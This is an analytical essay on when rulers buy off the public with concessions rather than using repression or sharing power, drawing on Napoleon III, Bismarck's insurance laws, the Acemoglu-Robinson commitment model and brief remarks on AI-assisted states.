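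An example with invented figures shows why coalition size matters. Suppose a ruler can spend 100 million francs either on cash for his supporters or on a water system worth 500 francs to each resident. If he needs 1,000 supporters, the cash would give each of them 100,000 francs, so they would prefer it. If he needs a million, the cash would give each of them only 100 francs, so they would prefer the water system. The theory therefore predicts private favours where coalitions are small and public services where they are large.

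Supporters who defect to a rival also risk being replaced once he takes office, whatever he might have promised them. If a million people are eligible for 1,000 places and he fills them at random, a defector has one chance in a thousand of getting one. The present ruler can therefore keep his supporters loyal with modest rewards when many people are eligible and he needs only a few of them.

This explains some things about Bonaparte that the class theories do not. His coalition would have been the generals, prefects and other senior men whose obedience he needed, while most of the seven million who voted for him belonged only to the selectorate. That would be why the officials got their old salaries back at once, while the mortgage banks planned for the peasants did not open. Restoring the vote also makes sense, because it gave millions of men a formal say without making him depend on any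 one of them.

Selectorate theory is less helpful in explaining why so many business owners outside the coalition welcomed the coup. Marx's explanation, that they feared the workers, is better. The theory can also become circular, because a researcher who identifies the coalition by who was paid will always find that the ruler paid his coalition. To avoid this, the researcher needs separate evidence of who belonged to the coalition, such as whose refusal to obey could have stopped the coup.

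### Could the claim about masking be wrong?

In the encyclopedia definition, selective reform disguises the power of a narrow ruling class. Supporters of this view can make it fit any policy, so no policy is evidence for it. If a government raises the minimum wage, they can say it is buying off the workers on the owners' behalf. If it refuses to raise the wage, they can say it is serving the owners openly. If it taxes the owners heavily, they can say it is protecting the owners' long-term interests from their own short-sightedness.

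Miliband made this charge against Poulantzas, whose notion of classes' "objective interests" he thought loose enough to allow "almost anything and everything". The sociologist Theda Skocpol complained that Marxists treated the state as serving the dominant class "by definition". Another sociologist, Fred Block, called relative autonomy a "cosmetic modification" of the Marxist habit of reducing state power to class power.

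The best reply is to name in advance the policies that the hidden beneficiary would never lose. Miliband's idea of a partnership is a starting point. He thought that capitalists would try to destroy a government if it threatened their interests in a fundamental way, or if they believed that it did. This can be tested once somebody has written down what counts as fundamental. For France in 1852 the list might have included private ownership of factories, banks and large estates, and the employer's right to hire and dismiss. Bonaparte would then have contradicted the theory by taking the owners' factories, but not by taxing and censoring them.

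He mostly passes this test. Factories and banks stayed in private hands, and even the bondholders could choose full repayment. But he confiscated the estates of the Orleans family, so a prediction that he would leave every large estate alone would have failed. It is reasonable to explain the confiscation as an attack on a rival dynasty rather than on property, but that explanation comes after the event. The evidence does fit a weaker prediction, that owners were safe if they did not threaten him. On that view, property looks more like a privilege the ruler can grant or withhold, and the ruler looks less like the servant of the owners.

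Whom a ruler serves is easiest to judge when the possible beneficiaries want different things. The bond conversion is weak evidence, because both Bonaparte and the industrialists gained from it. The railway licences are better evidence, because Bonaparte's friends made money from them while the country's most important bank had to carry the risk.

### The label in American politics

Several socialist writers have recently applied the idea of Bonapartism to Donald Trump's second presidency. Teso, in *Patrimonial Bonapartism* (2026), argues that Trump has gained real independence from the business coalition behind earlier governments. He combines this with Max Weber's idea of patrimonial rule, in which a ruler treats public office as part of his own household and expects personal loyalty from officials. His main evidence is an executive order, revived in 2025, that lets the president dismiss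 tens of thousands of senior civil servants. He also argues that Trump uses tariffs as a personal tool to extract concessions from companies and foreign governments.

Teso says the beneficiaries are politically connected investors, family firms, newer technology and cryptocurrency companies, and the energy and military industries. He recognises that this is a problem for his theory, because a Bonapartist ruler is supposed to serve capital in general. He answers that capital as a whole still has a veto, since the administration retreated from its most extreme tariff positions when the bond market reacted badly to them. This evidence is close to the kind of test proposed above, although bondholders include pension funds and foreign governments as well as American capitalists.

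Links' *Trumpism*, from a socialist journal, takes a similar position and borrows Gramsci's term "regressive Caesarism" for a government that manages a crisis without solving it. The American Marxist Chris Cutrone disagrees in *Bonapartism is not Bonaparte* (2025), arguing that liberals use "Bonapartism" to mean rule by a strongman, whereas for Marxists it means a bureaucratic state that has risen above society. He thinks Trump is in conflict with that state and that many of Trump's voters may have wanted to weaken it.

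The strongest objection to the label is that elections, courts and federalism still constrain the president. Teso lists the federal system and the limit on presidential terms among the obstacles to consolidating power, and Links accepts that the courts remain partly independent and that state and local governments can still act. Bonaparte faced no such obstacles after the coup, because he had dissolved the Assembly and could appoint and dismiss the prefects who governed the departments. An American president cannot dissolve Congress or dismiss a state governor, and the states run the elections. Any French parallel is with Bonaparte as the elected president of 1849 to 1851, when he still faced a legislature and a term limit, and that parallel alone is no reason to expect a coup.

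### Possible beneficiaries of an AI-assisted state

A government that uses AI to watch people and answer their complaints could serve several groups. The owners of AI companies might profit from the contracts and shape the rules. Security officials might control the records. A ruling party might use both to stay in office, or one leader might use them against his own party. These groups could cooperate for years, so an outsider would learn most from their conflicts. The table lists one thing each group should never lose if it is the real beneficiary.

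| Possible beneficiary | What it should never lose | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies | Ownership of their models and data centres, and the profits | The government takes over a leading company and the owners cannot prevent it |
| Security officials | Control of surveillance records and protection from investigation | An outside body opens the records and dismisses senior officers |
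| A ruling party | Control of senior appointments | The leader fills the top posts with outsiders and the party cannot remove them |
| One leader | The power to dismiss people in the other three groups | A party body, a court or the army overrules or removes him |

The political scientist José Kaire makes an argument of this kind about China in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), an interview published in July. He begins with dictatorships that open their economies, where officials, officers and other insiders fear that newly rich outsiders will push into the system. If those insiders are strong enough to threaten a coup, the leader has to reassure them, and one way is to repress the opposition. Kaire's example is Mexico, where presidents compensated the party elite for economic reforms by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. He estimates that most dictatorships that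 liberalised followed this pattern.

AI could change the leader's position by creating a new source of wealth and influence. Kaire points out that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has also promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and has disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If the new AI elites owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and make him less dependent on established elites.

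In terms of selectorate theory, Xi would be replacing some members of his coalition with others who are easier to control. The AI companies would gain money and access, but he could still withdraw both, so they would be more his clients than a ruling class. Kaire's theory also implies that a leader who no longer feared the old insiders would have less need to repress people for their sake, though he would be no more accountable to the public.

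Kaire suspects that China will fit his theory, but he says "I do not think we know yet how far that goes". His evidence shows that Xi has tightened his control over the AI sector. Showing that the sector has become a base of support for Xi would require a case in which AI executives helped him override powerful figures in the party or the army.

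## Did concessions keep Napoleon III and Bismarck secure?

Marx expected Louis-Napoleon's gifts to turn every class against him and his regime to collapse. Louis-Napoleon, who became Napoleon III, stayed in power for almost nineteen years after his coup, longer than any French regime had lasted since 1789, until a war with Prussia brought him down in September 1870. Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government in that war and became the first chancellor of the German Empire, made large concessions to workers in the 1880s while banning most of their party's activities. The German evidence is better than the French because researchers can compare places where a concession changed a lot with places where it changed little.

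### Building, voting and striking under the Second Empire

Rhoden (2023) describes the Second Empire as an authoritarian regime that kept voting rights and liberalised over time. In the 1850s the government named an official candidate in each constituency, the prefects printed his posters at public expense, and government-appointed mayors steered villagers towards him. Newspapers that criticised the regime risked suspension. After an Italian revolutionary tried to kill the emperor with bombs in 1858, a new security law let the authorities deport people with a political record without trial, and they sent several hundred to Algeria.

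Public works were the most visible concession. Georges-Eugène Haussmann, the prefect in Paris from 1853, drove boulevards through the old city and built sewers, parks and an aqueduct. At times the building trades employed perhaps a fifth of the city's workers. Paris borrowed much of the money, so the emperor could give builders work without immediately raising taxes. But demolition raised rents and pushed poorer families to the outskirts, and by the late 1860s the city's debts were a scandal.

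Trade policy fits Marx's argument best. In January 1860 Napoleon III signed a treaty with Britain that lowered duties on imports. Wine-growers and silk exporters gained, but cotton and iron manufacturers lost protection and were furious. Many Catholics had also turned against him because his 1859 war in Italy had led to the pope losing most of his territory. In November 1860 he let the deputies debate a reply to his annual speech and allowed newspapers to print full reports of their sessions. He had offended two groups of conservative supporters and was probably looking for new supporters among the liberals.

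Workers received their main political concession in May 1864, when a new law legalised strikes that involved no violence, threats or fraud. The law did not legalise trade unions, and meetings of more than twenty people still needed permission. This was a fairly pure case of selective responsiveness, since workers could now strike but could not lawfully keep up an organisation between strikes. The arrangement did not last long. Strikes spread in the late 1860s, and the government began to tolerate unions in 1868. In 1869 soldiers fired on crowds of strikers and their families in two mining districts, killing more than twenty people.

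Political reforms followed quickly. From 1868 newspapers could open without the government's permission, and people could hold public meetings more freely. In 1869 the deputies gained the right to propose laws, and in January 1870 the emperor appointed a ministry led by Émile Ollivier, a former republican opponent.

Opposition grew throughout the decade. In the legislative elections of 1857, government candidates won about 5.5 million votes and their opponents 0.7 million. The opposition won 2 million votes in 1863 and 3.4 million in 1869, when the government won 4.4 million. The opposition also won every seat in Paris in both of those elections. Paris had received more public works than anywhere else, and its working-class districts had been among Louis-Napoleon's strongest in 1848. Marx's prediction that opposition would spread to people who had received benefits was right about Paris.

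But it was wrong about the country as a whole, at least while the emperor was winning wars or avoiding them. On 8 May 1870 he asked voters to approve the liberal reforms made since 1860 and a new constitution that included them.

| Plebiscite | Question | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1851 | Keep Bonaparte in power and let him write a constitution | 7,481,231 | 647,292 | 92.0% |
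| November 1852 | Restore the Empire | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | 96.9% |
| May 1870 | Approve the liberal reforms | 7,350,142 | 1,538,825 | 82.7% |

The yes vote in 1870 was only about 131,000 lower than in 1851, although the no vote had more than doubled. Most of the no votes came from towns, and in Paris they were the majority. The countryside was still loyal after eighteen years, although Marx had expected mortgages and taxes to drive it away. Good harvest prices and new railways had probably helped, as had steady economic growth, which gave the emperor more to distribute.

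These figures overstate his support. The authorities printed only yes ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote no had to bring his own, and soldiers did not vote in secret. The question also tied the reforms to the emperor, so a voter who liked the reforms but disliked him could not approve one without the other, and some republicans urged people to vote against a freer constitution. Still, only 17 percent voted no, though 43 percent had backed opposition candidates a year earlier. Many who opposed the government in 1869 must have wanted it to change and been willing to keep the emperor once it did.

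### What the defeat at Sedan explains

France declared war on Prussia ten weeks after the plebiscite. On 2 September 1870 the emperor surrendered at Sedan with an army. When the news reached Paris, a crowd pushed into the legislature, republican deputies proclaimed a republic at the city hall, and hardly anyone tried to defend the Empire.

The regime fell when it did because of the war. The regime had just won a plebiscite by almost six million votes, its police were prosecuting the leaders of the workers' movement, and no opposition party was in a position to overthrow it. The war was also more than a desperate attempt to escape trouble at home. In a biography of Bismarck reviewed in *A Flight at Dusk* (Mitchell, 1992), the American historian Otto Pflanze argued that Bismarck deliberately provoked the crisis because he had decided that France "must either bend or be broken", and that the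 mood in Paris was much the same.

Domestic discontent better explains why the defeat ended the dynasty. Austria lost a war to Prussia in 1866, but its emperor, Franz Joseph, kept his throne after granting Hungary its own government. The comparison is imperfect because Franz Joseph was not taken prisoner and Bismarck offered him mild terms. But Napoleon III had an heir, as well as a regent in Paris, and the regency lasted only two days after Sedan because the capital had been voting against the regime for years.

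The emperor's need for popularity may also have weakened his army. After Prussia defeated Austria, he wanted to train many more conscripts, but military service was unpopular in the countryside and the deputies had become harder to control. The law they passed in 1868 was much weaker than the one he had proposed. A ruler with less need to please peasants and deputies might have had more trained men in 1870.

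The peasants did eventually abandon the Bonapartes. In February 1871 rural France elected many royalists, who promised peace, and very few Bonapartists. Marx had predicted that the peasants would turn away before Napoleon III's state fell, but they did so afterward, and the emperor had failed to protect them from the Prussian army rather than from their creditors.

### Bismarck bans a party and insures its voters

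German socialists formed a single party in 1875 and won 9.1 percent of the vote two years later. In 1878 two men separately tried to kill the German emperor. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*, Bismarck blamed the Social Democrats "though he knew better" and called new elections. The new, more conservative parliament passed a law banning all Social Democratic associations, meetings and newspapers. By the time the law lapsed in September 1890, courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison.

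The ban still allowed Social Democrats to stand for the Reichstag, the national parliament, and speak there. All men over 25 could vote, with a few exceptions such as those on poor relief, so the party's election results are a rare record of public support for a repressed movement.

Bismarck then tried to win over the party's voters. He said in 1881 that he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". The economic historian Felix Kersting, who translates the remark, describes the reforms in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (2025). The health insurance law of 1883 gave industrial workers medical care, medicine and up to thirteen weeks of sick pay at no less than half the local wage. Accident insurance followed in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. Health insurance accounted for 89 percent of the programme's spending before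 1890.

Marx would have asked who paid for Bismarck's insurance schemes. Workers paid two-thirds of the health insurance contributions, and employers paid the other third and all of the accident insurance contributions. Bismarck could therefore offer sick workers a real benefit at little cost to the treasury. It is unclear whether the health scheme moved any money from rich to poor, though later research found that it lengthened workers' lives.

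The national results, from German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview*, do not suggest that workers were grateful to him.

| Election | Social Democratic votes | Share | Seats (of 397) | Laws at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 493,000 | 9.1% | 12 | No ban |
| 1878 | 437,000 | 7.6% | 9 | Ban proposed but not yet passed |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 6.1% | 12 | Ban in force, no insurance |
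| 1884 | 550,000 | 9.7% | 24 | Health and accident laws passed |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 10.1% | 11 | Health and accident insurance in force |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 19.7% | 35 | All three insurance laws passed |

The party lost votes under the ban, and then its vote more than quadrupled after the first insurance laws. But Germany was industrialising, so each year there were more factory workers, the people most likely to vote Social Democratic. The party might have grown even faster without insurance, and national vote totals cannot show whether it would have.

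### Did insurance change how people voted?

To separate the effect of the reform from that of a growing working class, Kersting used differences in how many workers were already insured. Before the 1883 law, about 35 percent of industrial workers in Prussia, the largest German state, had health insurance through their employer, their guild or a local fund. All miners had it, as did about 60 percent of textile workers, but only 18 percent of workers in building and timber. The law therefore added much less coverage in a textile town than in a building town with the same number of workers.

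He used an official survey of firms from 1876, and other records from the same year, to estimate the share of each constituency's population that the law newly insured. He then compared results across 229 Prussian constituencies in the seven elections from 1874 to 1890, allowing for the shares of industrial workers and Protestants and for whether the authorities had banned a local socialist organisation. This difference-in-differences design tests whether places that the reform affected more began to vote differently from the others after it passed. Before 1884, voting had followed similar trends in both groups, which makes the comparison more believable.

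After the reform, the Social Democratic share of the vote rose by about 0.8 percentage points for every additional percentage point of the population that was newly insured. In 1884, the party gained about 1.6 points more in a constituency where the newly insured share was one standard deviation above average than in an otherwise similar average constituency. That difference is large compared with the party's average gain of 2.05 points. The parties that supported Bismarck seem to have lost votes in the same places, though this estimate is less certain. Turnout did not change noticeably.

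So the concession helped the party it was supposed to weaken, most likely because voters gave the Social Democrats the credit. The party had voted against the health law because it wanted a broader one, and it campaigned in 1884 as the party of real social reform. Bismarck then told parliament that without Social Democracy, and the fear of it, even the modest progress made so far would not exist. The party quoted this in later campaigns. Berlin's police chief reported privately that workers believed the party had won the reforms for them.

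The timing supports this explanation. The 1884 election took place after parliament passed the health law but before any worker received a payment under it, so voters were responding to a promised benefit and to the argument over who deserved credit for it.

Kersting acknowledges that his method compares places with one another, so it cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as workers across Prussia becoming slightly more loyal to the state because of the reforms. He also had no records of how individuals voted. He measured votes rather than union membership, so the study doesn't show whether insurance made workers less willing to join a union. Union membership in these years would be a poor guide to what workers wanted, because the ban covered many unions as well as the party.

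The insurance law did help workers to organise in another way. They could leave the official schemes and join mutual funds, which workers ran themselves. Employers paid nothing towards these funds, so members had to pay more, but about 800,000 people had joined by 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured. The Social Democrats held more than a thousand meetings to recruit members, and the Prussian interior minister told local officials to stop such meetings. This reform from above gave a banned party a legal reason to bring workers together, contrary to what Gramsci's idea of passive revolution would suggest.

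### A larger party and a tamer one

Historians who call Bismarck's reforms a success usually mean that workers became less revolutionary, even though more of them voted for the Social Democrats. Hans-Ulrich Wehler, a prominent critic of Bismarck's Germany, took this view, citing the party's support for the First World War. *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) adds that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and similar institutions. People with such posts had something to lose in a revolution.

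Kersting thinks the change began soon after the reforms. In the mid-1880s, 19 of the party's 24 deputies wanted to vote for a government subsidy to steamship lines because it would create shipyard work, even though the party opposed the colonial policy behind it. Kersting also used the surviving subscription lists of *Der Sozialdemokrat*, an illegal newspaper read by the party's radicals. The vote gains associated with health insurance were no larger in places where the paper had subscribers. The radicals are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but this does not show that insurance made the party moderate.

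The ban might well have made the socialist party more parliamentary even without the insurance laws, because the party could operate legally only in parliament. Thomson (2021), in *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition*, studied the government's power to expel socialist leaders from their home districts. After expulsions, the local party became less hierarchical, and the Reichstag deputies, who had the most reason to care about elections and practical reforms, took over leadership on doctrine.

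Researchers disagree about whether the repression reduced the Social Democrats' vote. Thomson found that expelling leaders did, but the effect faded after the first election and each further expulsion achieved less. In *The persistent electoral effects of the German Anti-Socialist Laws (1878-1890)*, Flügel, Haffert and Könneke mapped more than 2,000 bans on associations and publications and found that the party's vote rose most where repression was heaviest. In *Political Participation and Representation in Non-Democracies*, Bielefeld (2023) measured repression by local censorship decisions and also found more support for the party where repression was heavier.

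These results may be compatible. Socialists may have done badly at the next election in a district that lost its best organiser, then recovered once somebody replaced him, while closing a singing club or a newspaper might mostly have made people angry. Evidence from Bielefeld suggests that socialists joined harmless-looking associations, where they met new people and presented themselves as moderate reformers. However, the police probably worked hardest where they could see the party growing, which weakens the studies of bans and censorship. Comparing each district with its own past only partly solves this problem.

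Insurance did not make up for the repression either. If anything, Kersting found, the Social Democrats gained slightly more from insurance in constituencies where the authorities had banned a socialist organisation. Workers may have seen little reason to thank a government for sick pay when it had closed their club. George Strachey, the British envoy in Dresden and no admirer of socialism, gradually concluded during the 1880s that repressing the party was hopeless, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Social Democratic Movement*.

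### Bismarck falls and the Empire survives

In January 1890 the Reichstag refused to make the ban permanent. In the election that followed, the three parties that supported Bismarck fell from 220 seats to 135. In March the new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced him to resign. The socialist vote was one reason he lost office, but Wilhelm also wanted to govern for himself and disagreed with Bismarck about how to treat workers.

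Bismarck's concessions did not keep him secure, but the group around the throne stayed in power for 28 years after he left office in 1890. That year the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party but only 35 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, partly because rural constituencies had far fewer voters than those in the growing cities. By 1912 they had 34.8 percent of the vote and were the largest party in the Reichstag, but they still could not remove the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. Prussia also had a separate voting system that weighted votes by the taxes people paid. The monarchy fell in November 1918, after defeat in another war.

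The German case fits poorly with the hypothesis that concessions protect a narrow group by weakening the opposition. The group survived even though the opposition grew stronger, because the constitution kept elections from deciding the main questions. Insurance may have made the Social Democrats patient enough to tolerate that constitution, but the constitution would also have protected the emperor's government from an impatient party, unless that party was prepared to fight the army.

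### Was Bismarck a Bonapartist?

Engels counted Bismarck's Germany as a Bonapartist state, and several West German historians revived the idea in the 1970s. Wehler argued that Bismarck defended a threatened old order by combining repression with limited concessions and by distracting people with success abroad. In *Bismarck's Imperialism*, he called it a dangerous legend that rapid economic growth promotes social and political stability. Allan Mitchell examined Bonapartism as a model for Bismarck's politics in a 1977 article. According to The New York Review of Books, the East German historian Ernst Engelberg also used the label to suggest that Bismarck drew on a French model of populist dictatorship.

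According to Mitchell, Pflanze thought the Bonapartist label explains little because Bismarck did not need Napoleon III's example to be manipulative. That is a fair answer to the claim that Bismarck copied the French emperor, but two rulers can govern in the same way for similar reasons without either imitating the other. Pflanze also thought historians were mistaken to see an alliance between German capitalists and the autocratic state in the 1860s. This objection is more serious because Marx's theory depends on a bargain of that kind.

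Lothar Gall, who wrote on Bismarck and Bonapartism in 1976, called Bismarck a "white revolutionary" in his 1980 biography, meaning a man who remade Germany in the interests of its traditional elites. Gall also warned against treating Bismarck's later years as a success. He thought that in domestic politics Bismarck kept finding new things to exploit but never built anything that held the system together. Scholtyseck (2015), in the *Jahrbuch zur Liberalismus-Forschung*, writes that the debates of the 1970s now seem strange and that today's readers struggle to understand what the argument was about.

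The argument was partly about terminology, but the two regimes also differed in substance. Napoleon III claimed that the people had chosen him, and he held plebiscites to support this claim. Bismarck held office because a king had appointed him, and he lost it when a later king wanted him out. He came from the landed nobility, which still supplied many of Prussia's officers and senior officials, so it is hard to say that no class could govern. Bismarck's Germany therefore does not meet Marx's conditions very well, and it is better evidence about concessions and repression than about Bonapartism.

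Both men ruled for a long time while making concessions, and both faced more opposition at the end than when the concessions began. French peasants were still loyal in 1870, which is evidence against Marx's view that a ruler who gives to every class will lose them all. The Prussian elections count against the opposite view, that workers who receive a benefit will desert the party that demanded it. Neither case can show how long either man would have lasted if he had made no concessions, or had made the same ones without the police.

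## When does a ruler gain more from concessions than from repression or sharing power?

In a formal model, researchers can change one condition while holding the rest fixed, which they can't do with the careers of Napoleon III and Bismarck. A model can't replace evidence, but it helps to show when a ruler would gain more from granting concessions to the public than from using force, and when he would have to share power.

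The best-known model of this choice comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them. They developed their answer in a 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*.

### Why people may not believe a ruler's promise

In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from laws and institutions, and in a dictatorship the elite has all of it. De facto power is what a group can get by force or disruption. Citizens sometimes have a great deal of it because they are numerous, but only if they organise when the army cannot or will not stop them. Such opportunities are rare and usually come with a war, a failed harvest or a depression. People also give up less income by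 revolting in a recession (*A Theory of Political Transitions*).

At such a moment the ruler can offer land, higher wages or lower taxes. Citizens will want these concessions next year too, but by then the danger may have passed, leaving the ruler no reason to continue them. This is known as the commitment problem, because he cannot credibly promise to maintain concessions once the threat has gone. Citizens who foresee this may revolt even if he offers everything they could ask for this year.

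The ruler can make a promise of continued payments believable by handing the decision to people who want them to continue. If the majority elects the government that sets taxes, the poor no longer have to trust the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson cite J. R. Stephens, a campaigner in the British Chartist movement, who saw universal suffrage as a way to secure a working man's right to a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. A frightened government could have provided these things directly, but the vote would give workers a way to keep getting them after the government's fear had passed.

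Elites prefer to give up as little as possible. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in the British Parliament in 1831, he said nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting 1832 act left most people without a vote.

By this standard, Bonaparte did not share power when he restored the vote in 1851, because the new legislature had little power. Bismarck's insurance laws are harder to classify. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism persists, calls the welfare state a "commitment technology". A legal right to sick pay is harder to withdraw than a gift, especially from workers who have paid contributions for years. But the German government could still change the law, so this right protected workers less than control of the government would have.

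### What makes a promise good enough

A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on the frequency of threats. Suppose that citizens can revolt only in some years, which I will call threat years, and that a revolt in any other year is hopeless. The ruler pays the citizens in threat years and stops paying in quiet ones. In a threat year they accept his payment if

b/(1−β) + T[1 + βq/(1−β)] ≥ (1−μ)Y/(1−β)

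The left side is what they can expect if they accept. Their ordinary yearly income is b, and T is the largest payment the ruler can make in a threat year. They receive T now and in every later threat year, and each later year has probability q of being one. The discount factor β measures how much they value next year's income compared with this year's. The right side is what they can expect if they revolt. Y is the yearly income they would take over, and μ is the share of it that the fighting would permanently destroy.

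Let β be 0.9, so 100 francs next year are worth 90 today and a permanent yearly income is worth ten times its annual amount. Let b = 40, T = 20 and Y = 100. Accepting is then worth 420 + 180q, and revolting is worth 1,000(1−μ).

| Share destroyed by revolt (μ) | Value of revolting | Smallest chance of a threat (q) at which concessions are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 600 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 550 | 0.72 |
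| 0.50 | 500 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 450 | 0.17 |
| 0.58 | 420 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 400 | No concession needed |

If revolt would destroy half of the country's income, the citizens accept the payments only if they expect a threat in at least 44 percent of years. If it would destroy 55 percent, about 17 percent of years is enough. At 58 percent, they would accept a single payment even if they never expected another. At 60 percent, their ordinary income is worth as much to them as revolt, so the ruler does not need to pay them.

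A technology that makes revolt less worthwhile for citizens therefore first lets the ruler buy them off, then lets him stop paying them. Suppose threats come in 30 percent of years. When μ is 0.5, the ruler cannot buy off the citizens even with the full payment of 20. When μ is 0.55, paying about 13.5 in each threat year is enough. When μ reaches 0.6, he can stop paying. Someone who saw only the first change might conclude that stronger security forces make rulers more generous.

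A technology that makes threats rarer without making revolt less rewarding reduces the value of the ruler's promises to citizens. If μ stays at 0.55 and q falls from 0.3 to 0.1, perhaps because the police now break up most movements early, the value of accepting falls from 474 to 438, while revolt is still worth 450. The ruler then faces a threat only about once in ten years, but he can no longer settle it with money. Citizens know they probably won't get another chance for a long time, so they want something that will last.

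AI could change both numbers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might gradually lose control to AI, argues that an AI-enhanced security apparatus could make effective protest increasingly difficult and so weaken revolution as a last resort. Autonomous weapons would mainly increase the losses from a revolt, while surveillance of organisers would mainly make threats of revolt rarer. If the same programme did both, even a small increase in those losses might determine whether citizens accept payments or revolt. In the last example, raising μ from 0.55 to 0.57 would reduce the value of revolt to 430, and the citizens would accept the payments again.

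The model also conflicts with the idea that concessions keep a ruler safe by weakening organised opposition. In the model, the ruler's promises are believable because the opposition is still strong enough to threaten him again. If he grants higher wages and then uses the calm to dissolve the unions, workers have less reason to believe his next offer. Bonaparte did roughly this in 1852, when he dissolved the workers' associations while promising workers better ones.

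### Can citizens punish a broken promise?

The example pessimistically assumes that the ruler stops paying as soon as each threat passes and that everyone expects him to. But citizens could warn him that if he ever stops, they will revolt at the next opportunity. Acemoglu's 2024 lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, show that this threat lets the ruler promise more, though still only up to a limit.

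Using the figures above, suppose μ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, so that payments in threat years alone are not enough, and the ruler also pays 8 in every quiet year. Accepting is now worth about 503 to the citizens, slightly more than revolt. If the ruler's group receives the other 60 of yearly income, keeping the promise in a quiet year is worth about 509 to it. Breaking the promise would be worth only about 316, because the group would keep the whole 60 until the next threat year and then lose everything. A patient ruler would therefore keep paying.

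This solution works only if citizens notice the broken promise, remember it and trust one another to act when the chance comes, perhaps ten years later. If surveillance prevented them from coordinating, they could not punish the ruler, and he would have no reason to keep his promise in quiet years. Surveillance might also tempt a ruler to break his promise if he believed, rightly or wrongly, that the next threat would never come.

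AI might instead make promises easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that third-party "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce agreements between two parties in areas where enforcement is now difficult, such as international relations. A similar system could in principle release benefits to citizens every month even if the ruler objected. It would help only if he could not switch it off or empty the account that funds it, so he would have to share some power by letting somebody else control part of the budget.

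### When the ruler prefers force

The ruler's third option is repression, which lets him keep both his money and his power if it works. In Acemoglu's version of the model, repression always works in the year the ruler uses it, but it costs everyone a share of their income. The ruler compares this cost with that of the cheapest alternative that would prevent a revolt.

How much a ruler will bear to use force depends greatly on his alternative. In the country where threats come in 30 percent of years, a payment of about 13.5 in each threat year is enough if μ is 0.55, so the ruler will use force only if it costs him less than that. If μ is 0.5, the citizens do not believe his promises, and his alternative is to share power. The majority would then vote itself 20 every year, which is worth 200 in total, whereas repression is necessary only in threat years. Counting the present one and discounting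 those to come, he expects the equivalent of 3.7 threat years, so force is cheaper than sharing power as long as it costs less than about 54 each time.

A ruler whose promises nobody believes would therefore pay four times as much for repression as one who can buy off the public. The commitment problem also hurts citizens, because it can lead a ruler to use soldiers against them when a ruler they believed would have given them money.

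Inequality has a similar effect because it makes revolt more attractive to the poor but also raises the taxes that a poor majority would vote for, which gives the elite more reason to fight democracy. Acemoglu concludes that in this model democracy appears only at intermediate levels of inequality. In very equal societies the poor have too little to gain from revolt to threaten the elite, and in very unequal ones the elite prefers repression.

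The boundaries between these outcomes are not entirely sharp. Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction in 2018 to their 2000 article, and Acemoglu's slides include a middle range in which concessions alone are not quite enough to prevent a revolt. In that range, citizens may still hold back because they expect the ruler to extend the vote in a later crisis. The ruler does so with some probability, and citizens sometimes revolt. Even an observer who knew the costs exactly could not always predict the outcome.

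### Does the history fit?

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, built a welfare state without giving up elite rule, while Britain and France extended the vote. They argue that German workers were so well organised that they posed a frequent threat, which made the promise of future benefits believable. British and French workers were less organised and threatened their rulers only occasionally, so they needed the vote to secure future benefits.

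The model fits the growth of the Social Democratic vote better than Bismarck's own theory does. In the model, a concession works if it makes revolt less attractive than waiting, even if nobody is grateful for it. A growing opposition party would also have made the promise of future payments more believable. But most German men could already vote, so the power their rulers refused to share was control over ministers.

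France fits the model less well. In the model, the right to vote is permanent once granted, but the French republic took it back from about three million men after two years. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in their book that democracy is hard to overthrow because people build parties and unions around it and then defend them. In France those organisations had less than four years to grow before the coup, and the government was breaking them up for much of that time.

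Many studies have asked whether reform tends to come during unrest. But handouts and repression also come during unrest, as Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, so this timing cannot show when rulers prefer one response to the others. A better test is whether groups that often threaten their rulers receive less power than groups that rarely do. This prediction is unusual because most theories imply that well-organised groups win more.

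Dower and colleagues tested this in Russia, where in 1864 the tsar created elected district assemblies called *zemstva*, which could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each of 365 districts. They compared the peasants' share of seats with the frequency of peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. Because the surviving records of unrest are incomplete, they used only the variation in unrest that they could predict from how common serfdom had been in each district. They estimated that peasants would have 48.3 percent of the seats in a district at the 25th percentile of unrest, but 38.5 percent in one at the 75th.

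The effect runs in the direction Acemoglu and Robinson predict, but its size is less certain. A simple comparison without the correction gives a fall of only about one percentage point. The larger figure depends on assuming that serfdom affected the allocation of seats only through unrest. That assumption is easier to accept because the result held when Dower and colleagues used religious divisions instead of serfdom to predict unrest.

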